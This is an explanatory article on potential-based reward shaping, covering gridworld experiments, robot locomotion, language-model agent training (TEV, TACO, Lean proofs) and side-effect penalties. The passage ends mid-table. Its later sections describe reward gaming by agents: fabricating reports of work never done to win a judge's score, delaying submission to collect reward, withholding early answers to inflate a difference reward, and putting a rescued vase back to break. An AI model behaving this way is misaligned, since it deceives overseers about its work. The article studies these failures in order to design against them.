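Both tasks use a 9 × 9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, so the agent can't memorise where the gap is. Reaching the goal earns 1, minus a small deduction for time taken, and the software cuts the episode off after 324 steps.

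The agent sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid and has no memory. It learns with PPO for 3 million steps, with γ = 0.99.

Both potentials are −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One is based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other on the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. The difference matters when the agent has reached the lava but the gap is several cells to the side. Walking to the gap may increase the straight-line distance to the goal, so the first potential can fall along the right route, while the shortest-path potential rises with every step.

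The software computes both potentials from the full map, most of which the agent can't see. The original theorem covers agents that see the whole state, but the potentials cancel along any sequence of states, however the agent chose its actions. So shaping still shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, apart from a small term for episodes that run out of time (at most 0.99^324, or about 0.04, times the largest potential).

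*Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a vision model's score of a camera image as the potential for robot tasks. It states that the guarantee does not apply because an image shows only part of the state. This seems too cautious, because if the state determines the image, it also determines the score, and the potentials cancel as usual. A poor view can make the potential a bad guide, but it does not change which policy is best.

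Every 20,000 steps, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested each agent on 20 separate maps. Their main measure was the area under the success curve, which is roughly the success rate averaged over the whole of training. An agent that learns earlier scores higher. The table gives the average over ten runs:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
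| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat both alternatives with either view, by 0.27 to 0.39. The smallest of these differences was only just significant (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the same comparison with the smaller view was clearer (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not differ reliably from no shaping on this task, and it slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

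The unshaped agents mostly failed on the lava task because they didn't find the gap. In five runs with the larger view, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential solves this problem by leading the agent straight to the gap. On SimpleCrossing, the unshaped agents already did well, so shaping had little to improve.

As with the bicycle, the one-sided bonus led the agent to move in loops, and none of the 20 runs learned either task. In an episode that ran out of time, the agent collected about 11 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 in shaping rewards when it also lost reward for moving away.

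### A reward for stepping into lava

Suppose the agent is next to the lava and halfway to the goal in a straight line, so its potential is −0.5. Lava is a terminal state with a potential of zero, so stepping into it earns

```
0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5
```

The start is about 8.5 cells from the goal, so one step can raise the potential by at most 1/8.5 = 0.118, from −0.5 to −0.382. The best step towards the goal therefore earns

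```
0.99 × (−0.382) − (−0.5) = 0.12
```

Dying immediately earns about four times as much shaping reward as stepping forward, but the total over the whole episode is the same. After the step forward, which earns 0.12, the agent has another 0.382 of shaping reward to come, whether it reaches the goal or dies later. Discounted by one step and added to the 0.12, this makes 0.5, the same as dying immediately. From the start of the episode, the discounted shaping rewards total 1 for either ending. Only reaching the goal also earns the task reward, so avoiding the lava is still optimal.

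But the agent has to learn what later steps are worth before this balance can affect its choices. Early in training its estimates of future reward are poor, and the immediate 0.5 can easily outweigh the 0.12. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted that shaping would increase deaths at first. They counted the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| View | No shaping | Shortest path | Straight line |
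|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

They treat this comparison as exploratory, but the increase for the straight-line potential is large with both views.

The reward for stepping into lava can't explain why the two potentials led to different results. Halfway along the shortest path, stepping into lava also earns 0.5 under the shortest-path potential, and the best step forward earns only about 0.09, yet fewer episodes ended in lava with that potential. The straight-line potential probably did more harm because it also draws the agent up to the lava in places where there is no opening.

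In another set of runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep the agent away from the lava by subtracting 0.118 from the straight-line potential of every cell next to it. The death rate was 56.3%, no better than before. The agent loses about 0.118 in reward on entering such a cell and regains it on leaving, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. In the example above, this raises the reward for dying from 0.5 to about 0.62. The penalty also applies in the gap, the one place where the agent has to go near the lava.

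*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same problem in a task where an agent has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The potential is −0.9 before the agent picks up the coffee and −1 afterwards, so breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1. The designer can't give the bad ending a lower potential than the good one, because the guarantee requires the same potential in every terminal state. Raising the potentials of all nonterminal states above zero would turn the reward for breaking a decoration into a penalty, but delivering the coffee would then bring a similar penalty.

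### The runs that got stuck in loops

On SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, seven of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential ended with success rates between 94% and 100%. In the other three, the agents never learned the task. They went round in loops, and almost every episode ran out of time. No run failed like this without shaping, or with the same potential and the larger view.

The small reward for each step spent at a negative potential seemed the most likely cause of the failures. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. With discounting, reaching the goal is worth more than running out of time, but the reward at each step might still have kept an untrained agent in its loop.

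To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state and trained ten more agents. Standing still now gave no reward at the start and a penalty of almost 0.01 per step near the goal. If the reward for idling had been the only cause of the failures, they should have stopped, but two of the ten runs still never learned. When the agents always took the action they rated highest, they repeated a state in 47% of test episodes, compared with 41% before the shift.

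After the shift, five of the ten runs were still succeeding less than 5% of the time at 500,000 steps, compared with three before it. The per-step reward therefore can't explain all the failures. It could still have caused the original three, because the shift also introduced a new difficulty that may have caused the other two. The step into the goal now has a shaping reward of about −0.92, which cancels nearly all of the 0.94 task reward for a 20-step run.

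Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the cause open and suggest two other candidates. One is the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the reward still to come. Suppose two patches of floor look identical in a 5 × 5 view, but one is six cells from the goal and the other ten. For an agent that walks straight to the goal, the patches' values differ by about 0.04 without shaping. The shortest path from the start is 12 cells long, so the patches' potentials differ by 4/12, and with shaping their values differ by about 0.3. The critic has to give both patches the same estimate, so shaping makes its errors much larger.

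The other candidate is the training software, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. When shaping is added, the spread changes, and so does the size of the task reward the agent learns from.

If the critic were the problem, shaping should help less when the agent sees less. The registered test of view size found no clear difference in the number of steps from the gap to the goal, although the margins of error were wide. The average scores on SimpleCrossing do fit this prediction, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar make no claim from them.

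The study is a preprint that tests one learning algorithm with one set of default settings on 9 × 9 grids. Ten runs per condition are few for studying a failure that affects two or three of them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also didn't test an agent whose critic was given the shortest-path distance directly, so part of the advantage on the lava task may come from the extra information about the map rather than from shaping itself.

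### The offset and the scale

The shift by 1 is one way of changing the potential's level. Müller and Kudenko show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this level can determine whether an agent learns at all, even when the potential is perfect. On a 25 × 25 grid, they used the optimal value of each state as the potential. Every optimal move then had a total reward of zero, and every other move had a negative total reward.

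A Q-learning agent whose initial estimates were all 1 or all −1 did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes the agent try every action repeatedly. When the estimates start at −1, a poor action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. With initial estimates of zero, the agent learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, and a starting value 0.01 away from zero solved that problem.

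After the first try, an action's estimate rises if r + γQ_0 is greater than Q_0, where r is the total reward for the step and Q_0 is the initial estimate. The condition is therefore

```
r > (1 − γ) × Q_0
```

When the initial estimates are hard to change, as with a neural network, a designer can shift the potential instead. If ordinary steps earn nothing, the right shift is −Q_0. In a grid world where only the goal earned a reward, Müller and Kudenko tried three initial values with different shifts. For each initial value, only the matching shift led to the optimal route within 250,000 steps.

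The shift also changes the reward for ending an episode, and this can matter more. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, earning 1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The potential measures how upright the pole is. With γ = 0.99, lowering every potential by 100 adds 1 to the shaping reward for every step except the last, but also gives the agent about 100 when the pole falls. Agents trained with lowered potentials scored close to zero in every test, while those with unchanged or raised potentials learned faster than agents without shaping.

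In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and it loses 1 per step until it gets there. The shift that adds 1 per step gave the best results. It also adds about 100 at the end, but the agent gets this reward only for succeeding, because the hilltop is the only terminal state. On the lava task, the same shift would also give the agent about 100 when it dies.

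Müller and Kudenko show that if the goal earns 1, other steps earn nothing and the estimates start at zero, the potential of any state next to an ending should lie between 0 and 1. If it is above 1, the step into the goal has a negative total reward, and if it is below 0, the step into a bad ending has a positive one. The potentials in the lava experiments ran from −1 to 0, so they were below the lower limit everywhere except at the goal.

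### When the potential is a value function

The perfect potential helped Q-learning once the initial estimates were right, but it may not help PPO. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) trained PPO to act as a broker in a simulated trading game with a known mathematical solution, so the exact optimal value of each state could serve as the potential.

Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 over five pairs of runs, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14. The agents had plenty of room to improve, since unshaped agents in the main test averaged −7.06 and the optimal policy earned 0.13. Noise may partly explain the lack of a clear benefit. The next state depends on random market movements, so its potential does too, and shaping increased the standard deviation of the rewards by about 75%. Five pairs could also be too few to detect a moderate benefit.

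Wong and Campajola also multiplied every reward by 100 in a separate test without shaping. This can't change which policy is best, but it lowered the payoff in all five runs. That result makes the second explanation for the looping agents, the changed scale of the rewards, more plausible.

Designers rarely know the optimal values, but the agent is always estimating them. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, and updates it throughout training. For a simple value-learning method, this is provably the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and the values the agent learns are one third the size. The potential adds no new information about the task, so any benefit comes from the change in how the agent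 learns.

They tested the method on 40 Atari games with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. Scores improved by more than 10% on 21 games and got worse on 6. These figures are biased upward because they chose the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the scores, with five runs per value. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human performance, and the best overall results came with η at about 2.

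Their proof that learning converges covers values of η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The smallest value they tested on Atari was 0.5, about 100 times that limit, so the proof doesn't cover those runs.

Bahrpeyma warns that such methods create a feedback loop, because the potential comes from estimates that the agent updates using the shaped rewards. He suggests computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network, but notes that this is not an established solution. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected the slower copy to help, but found that the current network worked much better.

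Potentials computed from a formal description of the task have also had mixed results. In *Reward Machines*, they helped two of three learning methods on grid worlds, but made all three worse when one agent had to learn ten tasks in a world of moving balls. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of safe learning, a similar potential made training on one grid world slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy.

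### A running humanoid

For robots, the main benefit may be that the designer has less tuning to do. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. In one version, the reward at every step included a score for keeping the robot's torso upright, holding its body at a height of 0.6 metres and using its legs symmetrically. In another, the reward included the change in that score instead. A third version used neither.

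All three versions reached similar performance, and the potential-based one learned only slightly faster. But its final task reward varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946 over ten runs, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 without hints. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The potential-based version kept working across most of this range, while large direct rewards made the robot follow the hints at the expense of running well.

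Direct rewards give the robot the full score again at every step, so a heavy weight soon outweighs the task, whereas potential-based rewards count only changes in the score, so the robot earns it once, by improving it. Robots trained with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' guess of 0.6. Those trained with potential-based rewards averaged 0.639 metres, since they could depart from the guess when it didn't suit their way of running.

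Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the shaping reward made training unstable, so they used plain differences in potential while the learner kept a discount factor of 0.99. This is not exact potential-based shaping, because the mismatch adds 1% of the potential to the reward at each step, equivalent to a very weak direct reward. They gave up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy to get faster and more stable training, and the robots still depended much less on the exact weights.

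A more recent robot study suggests that the benefit depends on the rest of the reward. *MAPL* (2026) learns rewards for walking robots from preferences about several aspects of their movement, and also uses differences in potential. Removing the differences made its robots learn more slowly and perform worse on all four tasks. Adding them to two competing methods often made training unstable or caused it to stall early. The paper attributes this to poorly structured rewards in those methods, but the comparison does not test that explanation.

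## Language-model agents paid for measured progress

A language-model agent on a long computer task may run commands for dozens of turns before it submits anything. If only a correct submission earns a reward, an agent that never makes one has no reward to learn from. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, therefore measured after every turn how much of the task was done and rewarded the agent for the change.

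The 1,170 practice tasks cover seven fields, including software engineering, data engineering and security. In one task, the agent has to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database. The program that generates this task creates the correct data, then damages the files in known ways, such as duplicating or deleting records. The agent sees only the damaged files. The program keeps the correct data, so it can grade both half-built and finished databases.

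### The progress score

The potential is a weighted sum over checkpoints. The retail task has nine, such as loading the sales records, linking the tables and computing totals. Each checkpoint has a partial score between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A checkpoint counts for no more than the worst of the checkpoints it depends on:

```
Φ(s) = sum over checkpoints of
       weight × lowest score among the checkpoint and its prerequisites
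```

If the sales records score 0.4, totals that depend on them count for at most 0.4, even if the totals are right. The untouched files score 0, and the agent's files score 1 exactly when they would pass the strict pass/fail check.

After each turn the agent receives 0.25 times the plain difference in potential, and a correct submission earns a further 1. There is no discounting and the starting potential is 0, so the differences telescope. The whole attempt earns

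```
R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(s_T)
```

An agent that overwrites a correct table with a wrong one loses the reward it had earned for that table.

### Why the final score stays in the sum

Training compares attempts at the same task. In GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces it:

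```
advantage = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group
```

Under a pass/fail reward, if every attempt in a group fails, all of the group's advantages are zero. If the model passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model in the study solved about 3% of the practice tasks.

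Hu and colleagues checked this on 12 versions of the retail task, with eight attempts at each by the untrained model and eight by the trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a pass/fail reward would have taught the model nothing from any of the 24 groups. The progress scores differed within every group, with attempts ending at levels from 0.05 to 1. (An attempt can reach 1 and still fail, because the model may use up its token allowance before it submits.)

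The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell would require a final potential of zero, so every failing attempt would again total zero, however far it had got. When training gives credit to whole attempts, shaping that satisfies the theorem has no effect. It adds the same amount, −Φ(s_0), to every attempt from the same start, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Hu and colleagues keep the final potential and state that this changes the objective. Cipollone and colleagues also keep it to give credit for unfinished work, but they take their final policy from a second learner trained on the original reward. TEV has a single learner, so its final model is trained on the changed objective.

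### Does passing always beat failing?

Hu and colleagues argue that the change is mild because any passing attempt outscores any failing one. This is correct, since a passing attempt has a final potential of 1 and earns 1.25, while a failing attempt earns at most 0.25.

But training raises an average over many attempts, and the averages can come out in a different order:

| Policy | Pass rate | Final potential when it fails | Average reward |
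|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.625 |
| B | 40% | 0.9 | 0.635 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0.125 |
| D | 0% | 0.69 | 0.173 |

B earns more than A although it passes less often, and D earns more than C although it never passes. Hu and colleagues derive the limit themselves. If the less successful policy passes with probability p_1 and the other with p_2, the order can reverse only when

```
p_2 − p_1 < 0.25 × (1 − p_1) / 1.25
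```

The right-hand side is at most 0.2. This limit is reassuring for a model that passes most of the time, but much less so for one that passes 3% of the time, since it could triple its pass rate and still be well inside the limit. The reversal also requires the better policy to fail with almost nothing done and the worse one to fail close to the end, which are unlikely to happen together. More often, a model that gets further will also pass more.

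The same trade can occur between tasks. A model with limited capacity might earn more reward by getting most of the way through a hundred tasks than by finishing ten and leaving the rest untouched.

### What the training achieved

The trained 27-billion-parameter model, TEV-27B, attempted 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Given five tries at each task, it solved five of the 18 at least once, up from three before training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also solved five. TEV-27B's single-try success rate was 16%, up from 12% before training, while the other two models each reached 28%. On computing tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, its single-try success rate rose from 9% to 14% on version 3.0 and from 4% to 10% on version 4.0.

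These comparisons combine the effect of the new practice tasks with the effect of the reward. To separate them, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, on the same tasks with different rewards, and tested it on the same 18 exam tasks:

| Reward in training | Average score | Average of best of five | Tasks solved in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
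| Pass/fail only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Pass/fail plus the potential itself, every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Pass/fail plus differences, one average for all turns | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Pass/fail plus differences, as in TEV | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |

The progress score clearly improved partial results, but the only evidence that it helped agents finish tasks is one extra finished task. All the runs used the same random seed, so the smaller differences may be luck. Training also took less compute. The software discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and generates new ones, so a training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with the pass/fail reward and 9.0 with TEV's.

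The last two rows differ in how turns receive credit. In TEV, each turn gets credit for the rewards from that turn onwards, which telescope to 0.25 × (final potential − potential before the turn), plus 1 for a pass. Training compares this total with the totals for the same turn in the other attempts. Late turns have less progress left to make, so comparing them with a single average for all turns makes good late turns look poor.

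### Adding the scores up

A designer could also reward the agent with the progress score itself after every turn. Suppose one attempt moves steadily towards the goal, and another gets stuck:

| | Steady attempt | Stuck attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Score after each turn | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, then 0.6 six times |
| Sum of the scores | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Sum of the differences, from a start of 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

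Summing the scores nearly doubles the reward of the worse attempt. That attempt overtakes the steady one after three turns at 0.6, and every further turn adds 0.6 to its total. The differences between successive scores are zero while the agent is stuck.

An agent that plans to maximize the sum of its rewards also has a reason to delay finishing. In TEV, an agent with a complete database would gain 0.25 for each turn it delayed submitting, up to its limit of 64 tool calls.

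Hu and colleagues report that rewarding the potential itself, rather than its change, led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of space before submitting. But they also set γ = 0 for that run, so each turn got credit only for its own reward. An action can't change the potential of the state before it, so when later rewards don't count, rewarding Φ(s_t) favours the same action as rewarding Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_(t−1)). The run therefore tests whether a turn should get credit for its later consequences, rather than whether to reward the potential or its change.

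Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, offer a more direct comparison. Their model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of the picture. The training software interrupts it twice to demand an immediate answer, once before the code runs and once after the model has studied the result. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if the software can't read it. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. In another run they added the two scores:

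| Answer before, then after | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Right, wrong | −2 | 0 |

Differencing gave an average accuracy of 72.0% over five benchmarks, and summing gave 67.5%. With only two scores per attempt, the model could not gain from extra turns. Another fault of the sum is that it gives the same reward to a tool call that corrects the answer as to one that makes it wrong, as the first and last rows show.

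Feng and colleagues blame the poor result on gaming, since the model could write its answer early in its reasoning and the answers given at both interruptions would copy it. They cite a training curve on which the summed version rose fastest at first and then fell behind. But that curve tracks the reward for final answers, so it shows that summing worked badly but doesn't directly show that the model gamed the interruptions.

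### Scores for steps and scores for states

Rewarding the difference between successive scores makes sense when each score measures how much of the task is done. Many scores in mathematical reasoning instead measure whether a single step is correct. If one step of a proof scores 0.9 and the next scores 0.8, the proof has not gone backwards and shouldn't be penalized by 0.1. Summing these scores is also wrong, because it rewards long arguments. Since one wrong step can ruin a proof, the lowest score is often the most informative. TEV applies the same idea inside its potential, where a checkpoint can't count for more than its weakest prerequisite.

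*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes training models on step scores from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. In a correct proof, every tactic gets 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and every tactic from the error onwards gets −0.1 because it builds on something invalid. Training adds these scores to the usual reward for the whole proof.

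In the main version, each tactic gets credit only for its own score. Kim and Yun also tried crediting it with the scores of the tactics that follow. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 32 or 64 tries, on two sets of test problems:

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
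| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Each tactic's own score | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Later scores included | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

Including later scores was worse in all four columns, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, with standard deviations of up to 0.8. Kim and Yun found this kind of credit unstable because its size varies so much. Without discounting, the first tactic would get a credit of 10 in a correct ten-tactic proof and 3 in a correct three-tactic proof, so a proof padded with harmless tactics would get more credit than a short one.

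They describe a weakness in their own treatment of failed proofs. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a linear arithmetic tactic that couldn't handle the problem. Only this last tactic received the larger penalty. The substitutions were valid, so they counted as sound even though they brought the proof no closer.

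### A potential for each proof

Kim and Yun relate their rewards to potential-based shaping by working backwards through a finished proof. They set the last potential to zero and choose each earlier one so that the differences equal the rewards. This is possible for any list of numbers, so it places no restriction on the rewards. Take two three-tactic proofs that begin with the same tactic, one correct and one with an error in the second tactic:

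| | Rewards | Potential at the start | After the first tactic | After the second | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 1, 1, 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Failed proof | −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two proofs are in the same state after the first tactic, but that state has a potential of −2 in one proof and 0.2 in the other. The theorem requires each state to have a single potential. The two proofs would also have the same total under a real potential that ended at zero, but their totals are 3 and −0.25. Kim and Yun accept that the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same, and they offer the potential only as a way to think about their rewards.

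They also describe an ideal potential, the probability that the partial proof will lead to a complete, correct proof. In their model, this probability rises with every tactic that causes no error. Their own Olympiad example suggests otherwise, since a valid tactic can lead toward a dead end and make success less likely.

TACO comes closer to a true potential, because its score depends on the reasoning so far. Feng and colleagues note that the theorem would justify adding such differences, but they claim no guarantee for the full method. Training normalises the differences within a group and assigns one value to the whole attempt, instead of adding a reward at each step. The design departs from the theorem in two other ways. It keeps the second score in the sum, although their version of the theorem sets the final potential to zero. It also ignores negative differences and relies on the reward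 for the final answer to penalise harmful tool calls.

Normalising can distort the objective even if the rewards themselves are sound. Suppose four attempts at a TEV task all fail, two with a final potential of 0.26 and two with 0.69. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and 1. Four attempts of which two pass and two achieve nothing also get 1 and −1. The weight of 0.25 was meant to keep progress less important than passing, but in a group with no passes it cancels, as Hu and colleagues note. (If the software only subtracts the average, the weight still counts.)

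### When the judge changes its mind

TEV's scorer is a fixed program that always gives the same files the same score, but a language-model judge may give them different scores, and a designer may retrain it as the agent improves. The differences still telescope if the software stores each score, adds it at one turn and subtracts it at the next. Every score between the first and last then cancels, even if it was wrong or a different judge gave the next one. If the software also sets the last score to zero, the differences in each attempt sum to the negative of its first score. A changing judge then can't alter which policy is best, provided that the agent can't influence that first score.

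The intermediate scores no longer cancel if the judge rescores the previous state at each turn and gives a different answer. Suppose it scores the states 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 as the agent reaches them, but later rescores the 0.4 state as 0.3 and the 0.6 state as 0.5. The rewards are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9 instead of 0.7. Random differences average out and only add noise. But if the second score is consistently 0.1 lower, every turn after the first adds an extra 0.1 to the reward, and an agent that does nothing for 60 turns receives 5.9.

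Even when the scores are stored, changing the judge can distort the reward if the last score stays in the sum. If the designer replaces the judge halfway through an attempt, and the new judge gives 0.7 to files that the old one scored at 0.5, the agent earns 0.2 for a turn in which it did nothing. The judge should stay the same throughout an attempt and across a group of attempts. If it varies within a group, attempts scored by a lenient version will get higher advantages than equally good ones scored by a strict version.

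In TACO, the judge is partly the model itself, because the potential depends on what the model would answer at that moment. Both scores in an attempt come from the same version of the model, so they are comparable, but the potential changes between versions. As the model learns to answer a question without the tool, its first score rises to 1, and a tool call that used to earn 2 earns nothing. This change is useful because the call is no longer needed.

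### Raising the score without doing the task

When the last potential stays in the sum, the differences telescope, so the agent gains nothing from loops or delays but still receives the final score in full. Suppose scores start at 0 and an honest attempt moves through 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Another agent writes a convincing report about work it never did, and a careless judge gives it 0.95. The differences add up to 0.7 for the honest attempt and 0.95 for the false report. An agent that can choose when to stop may also stop while its score is briefly too high.

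Setting the last potential to zero would remove this incentive, but also the credit for unfinished work. A designer who wants to keep that credit therefore has to make the score hard to raise without real progress.

Before training, Hu and colleagues automatically test every practice task against 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files, copying the input, producing a minimal file in the right format and looking for the hidden answers. They reject the task unless all 14 get a progress score of zero. The agent can't see the progress scorer or the pass/fail check, and the two share no code, so that a fault in one does not carry over to the other. The 14 tests cover only the tricks that the designers thought of, so a model that makes thousands of attempts may find others.

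A trick of this kind could earn at most 0.25, but in a group without a pass, normalisation removes the effect of that limit on the advantage. If seven of eight attempts score zero and the eighth raises its potential to 0.3 by cheating, the eighth gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. An honest pass among seven attempts that score zero would get the same advantage. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Yu Wang in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed when the extra reward did not match the task. They consider their own reward safe in groups without a pass only because it measures real progress.

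TACO can be gamed at a different point, the start of the sum. In TEV the agent can't affect the first potential, which is 0 for the untouched files. In TACO the model writes some reasoning before the first interruption, so it can influence both scores. If it answers correctly both at the interruption and at the end, the difference is 0. If it keeps its early reasoning vague, answers wrongly at the interruption and then uses the tool to reach the same final answer, the difference is 2. Feng and colleagues prove that the difference resists gaming by changes that raise both scores equally, which covers writing the answer early but not holding it back. They give the difference a weight of only 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, which reduces the reward for holding back.

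A designer can look for gaming by tracking the pass rate separately from the progress score, as Hu and colleagues do by reporting results from the strict check. A progress score that rises while the pass rate stays flat may indicate gaming, but it can have other causes. In one group of eight attempts at the retail task, the trained model built a complete database but ran out of tokens before submitting it.

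## The vase on the conveyor belt: paying for a rescue or for an intact vase

A designer can also reward an agent for an act, such as a rescue, whatever happens afterwards. In a small test environment from research on side effects, an agent rewarded this way undoes its own work.

DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, on the podcast AXRP (2021), described side effects as changes to the world that an agent didn't need to make to achieve its objective. For example, a robot crossing a room might break a vase it could have gone around. Designers can't list every such change in advance, so some researchers add a general penalty for changing the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues built small grid worlds to test whether these penalties cause problems of their own.

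In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty takes the vase off and leaves it off, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 means a broken vase. Under some penalties, the agent takes the vase off, collects the 50 and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

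### Why the agent puts it back

At each step the agent receives

```
task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)
```

where β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

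The agent puts the vase back only under the inaction baseline. If it had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent is penalized for that deviation at every step until the vase breaks or the episode ends. It receives the reward of 50 once and keeps it whatever happens to the vase. Moving doesn't reduce its reward in this environment, so even a tiny β makes it worthwhile to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best one for each penalty, but several penalties still scored 0.

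The result also depends on how the penalty measures deviation. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages over all states, measuring how much harder each is to reach than it would be from the baseline. Attainable utility compares how well the agent could do on a set of other reward functions. The discounted versions take account of the number of steps needed, while the undiscounted ones ask only whether the agent can get there at all. With the inaction baseline, the agents behaved as follows:

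| Measure of deviation | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Puts it back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Puts it back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | Puts it back | Puts it back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes puts it back | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | Puts it back | Not tested |

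The two successful penalties don't apply to the rescue, because an agent with an intact vase can still put it back on the belt and let it break. Under discounting, the few steps this takes make the broken-vase state slightly less reachable. At a discount factor of 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.95 instead of 1, and that small loss is enough. A penalty on gains in reachability also applies to the rescue, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase. Krakovna and colleagues think the mixed result probably comes from incomplete learning.

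In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) ran seven agents in a similar environment, and only the two with an inaction baseline put the vase back. To prevent this, they introduced the stepwise baseline, which penalizes the agent for the rescue once, on the move that earns the reward, and not for leaving the vase alone afterwards.

The problem therefore comes from combining a reward for an act with a penalty for a state. The stepwise baseline makes the penalty apply to acts as well, but the designer could instead make the reward depend on the vase's state.

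### Three rewards for one rescue

The potential is 1 while the vase is off the belt and intact, and 0 while it is on the belt or broken. The table compares two runs. In one, the agent takes the vase off the belt on its first move and puts it back on the second, and the vase breaks on the third. In the other, the agent leaves the vase safely off the belt. The table omits the penalty, scales the rescue reward down to 1, and assigns the end-state reward to the last move.

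| | One-time payment for the rescue | Plain difference reward | End-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back and broken, γ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
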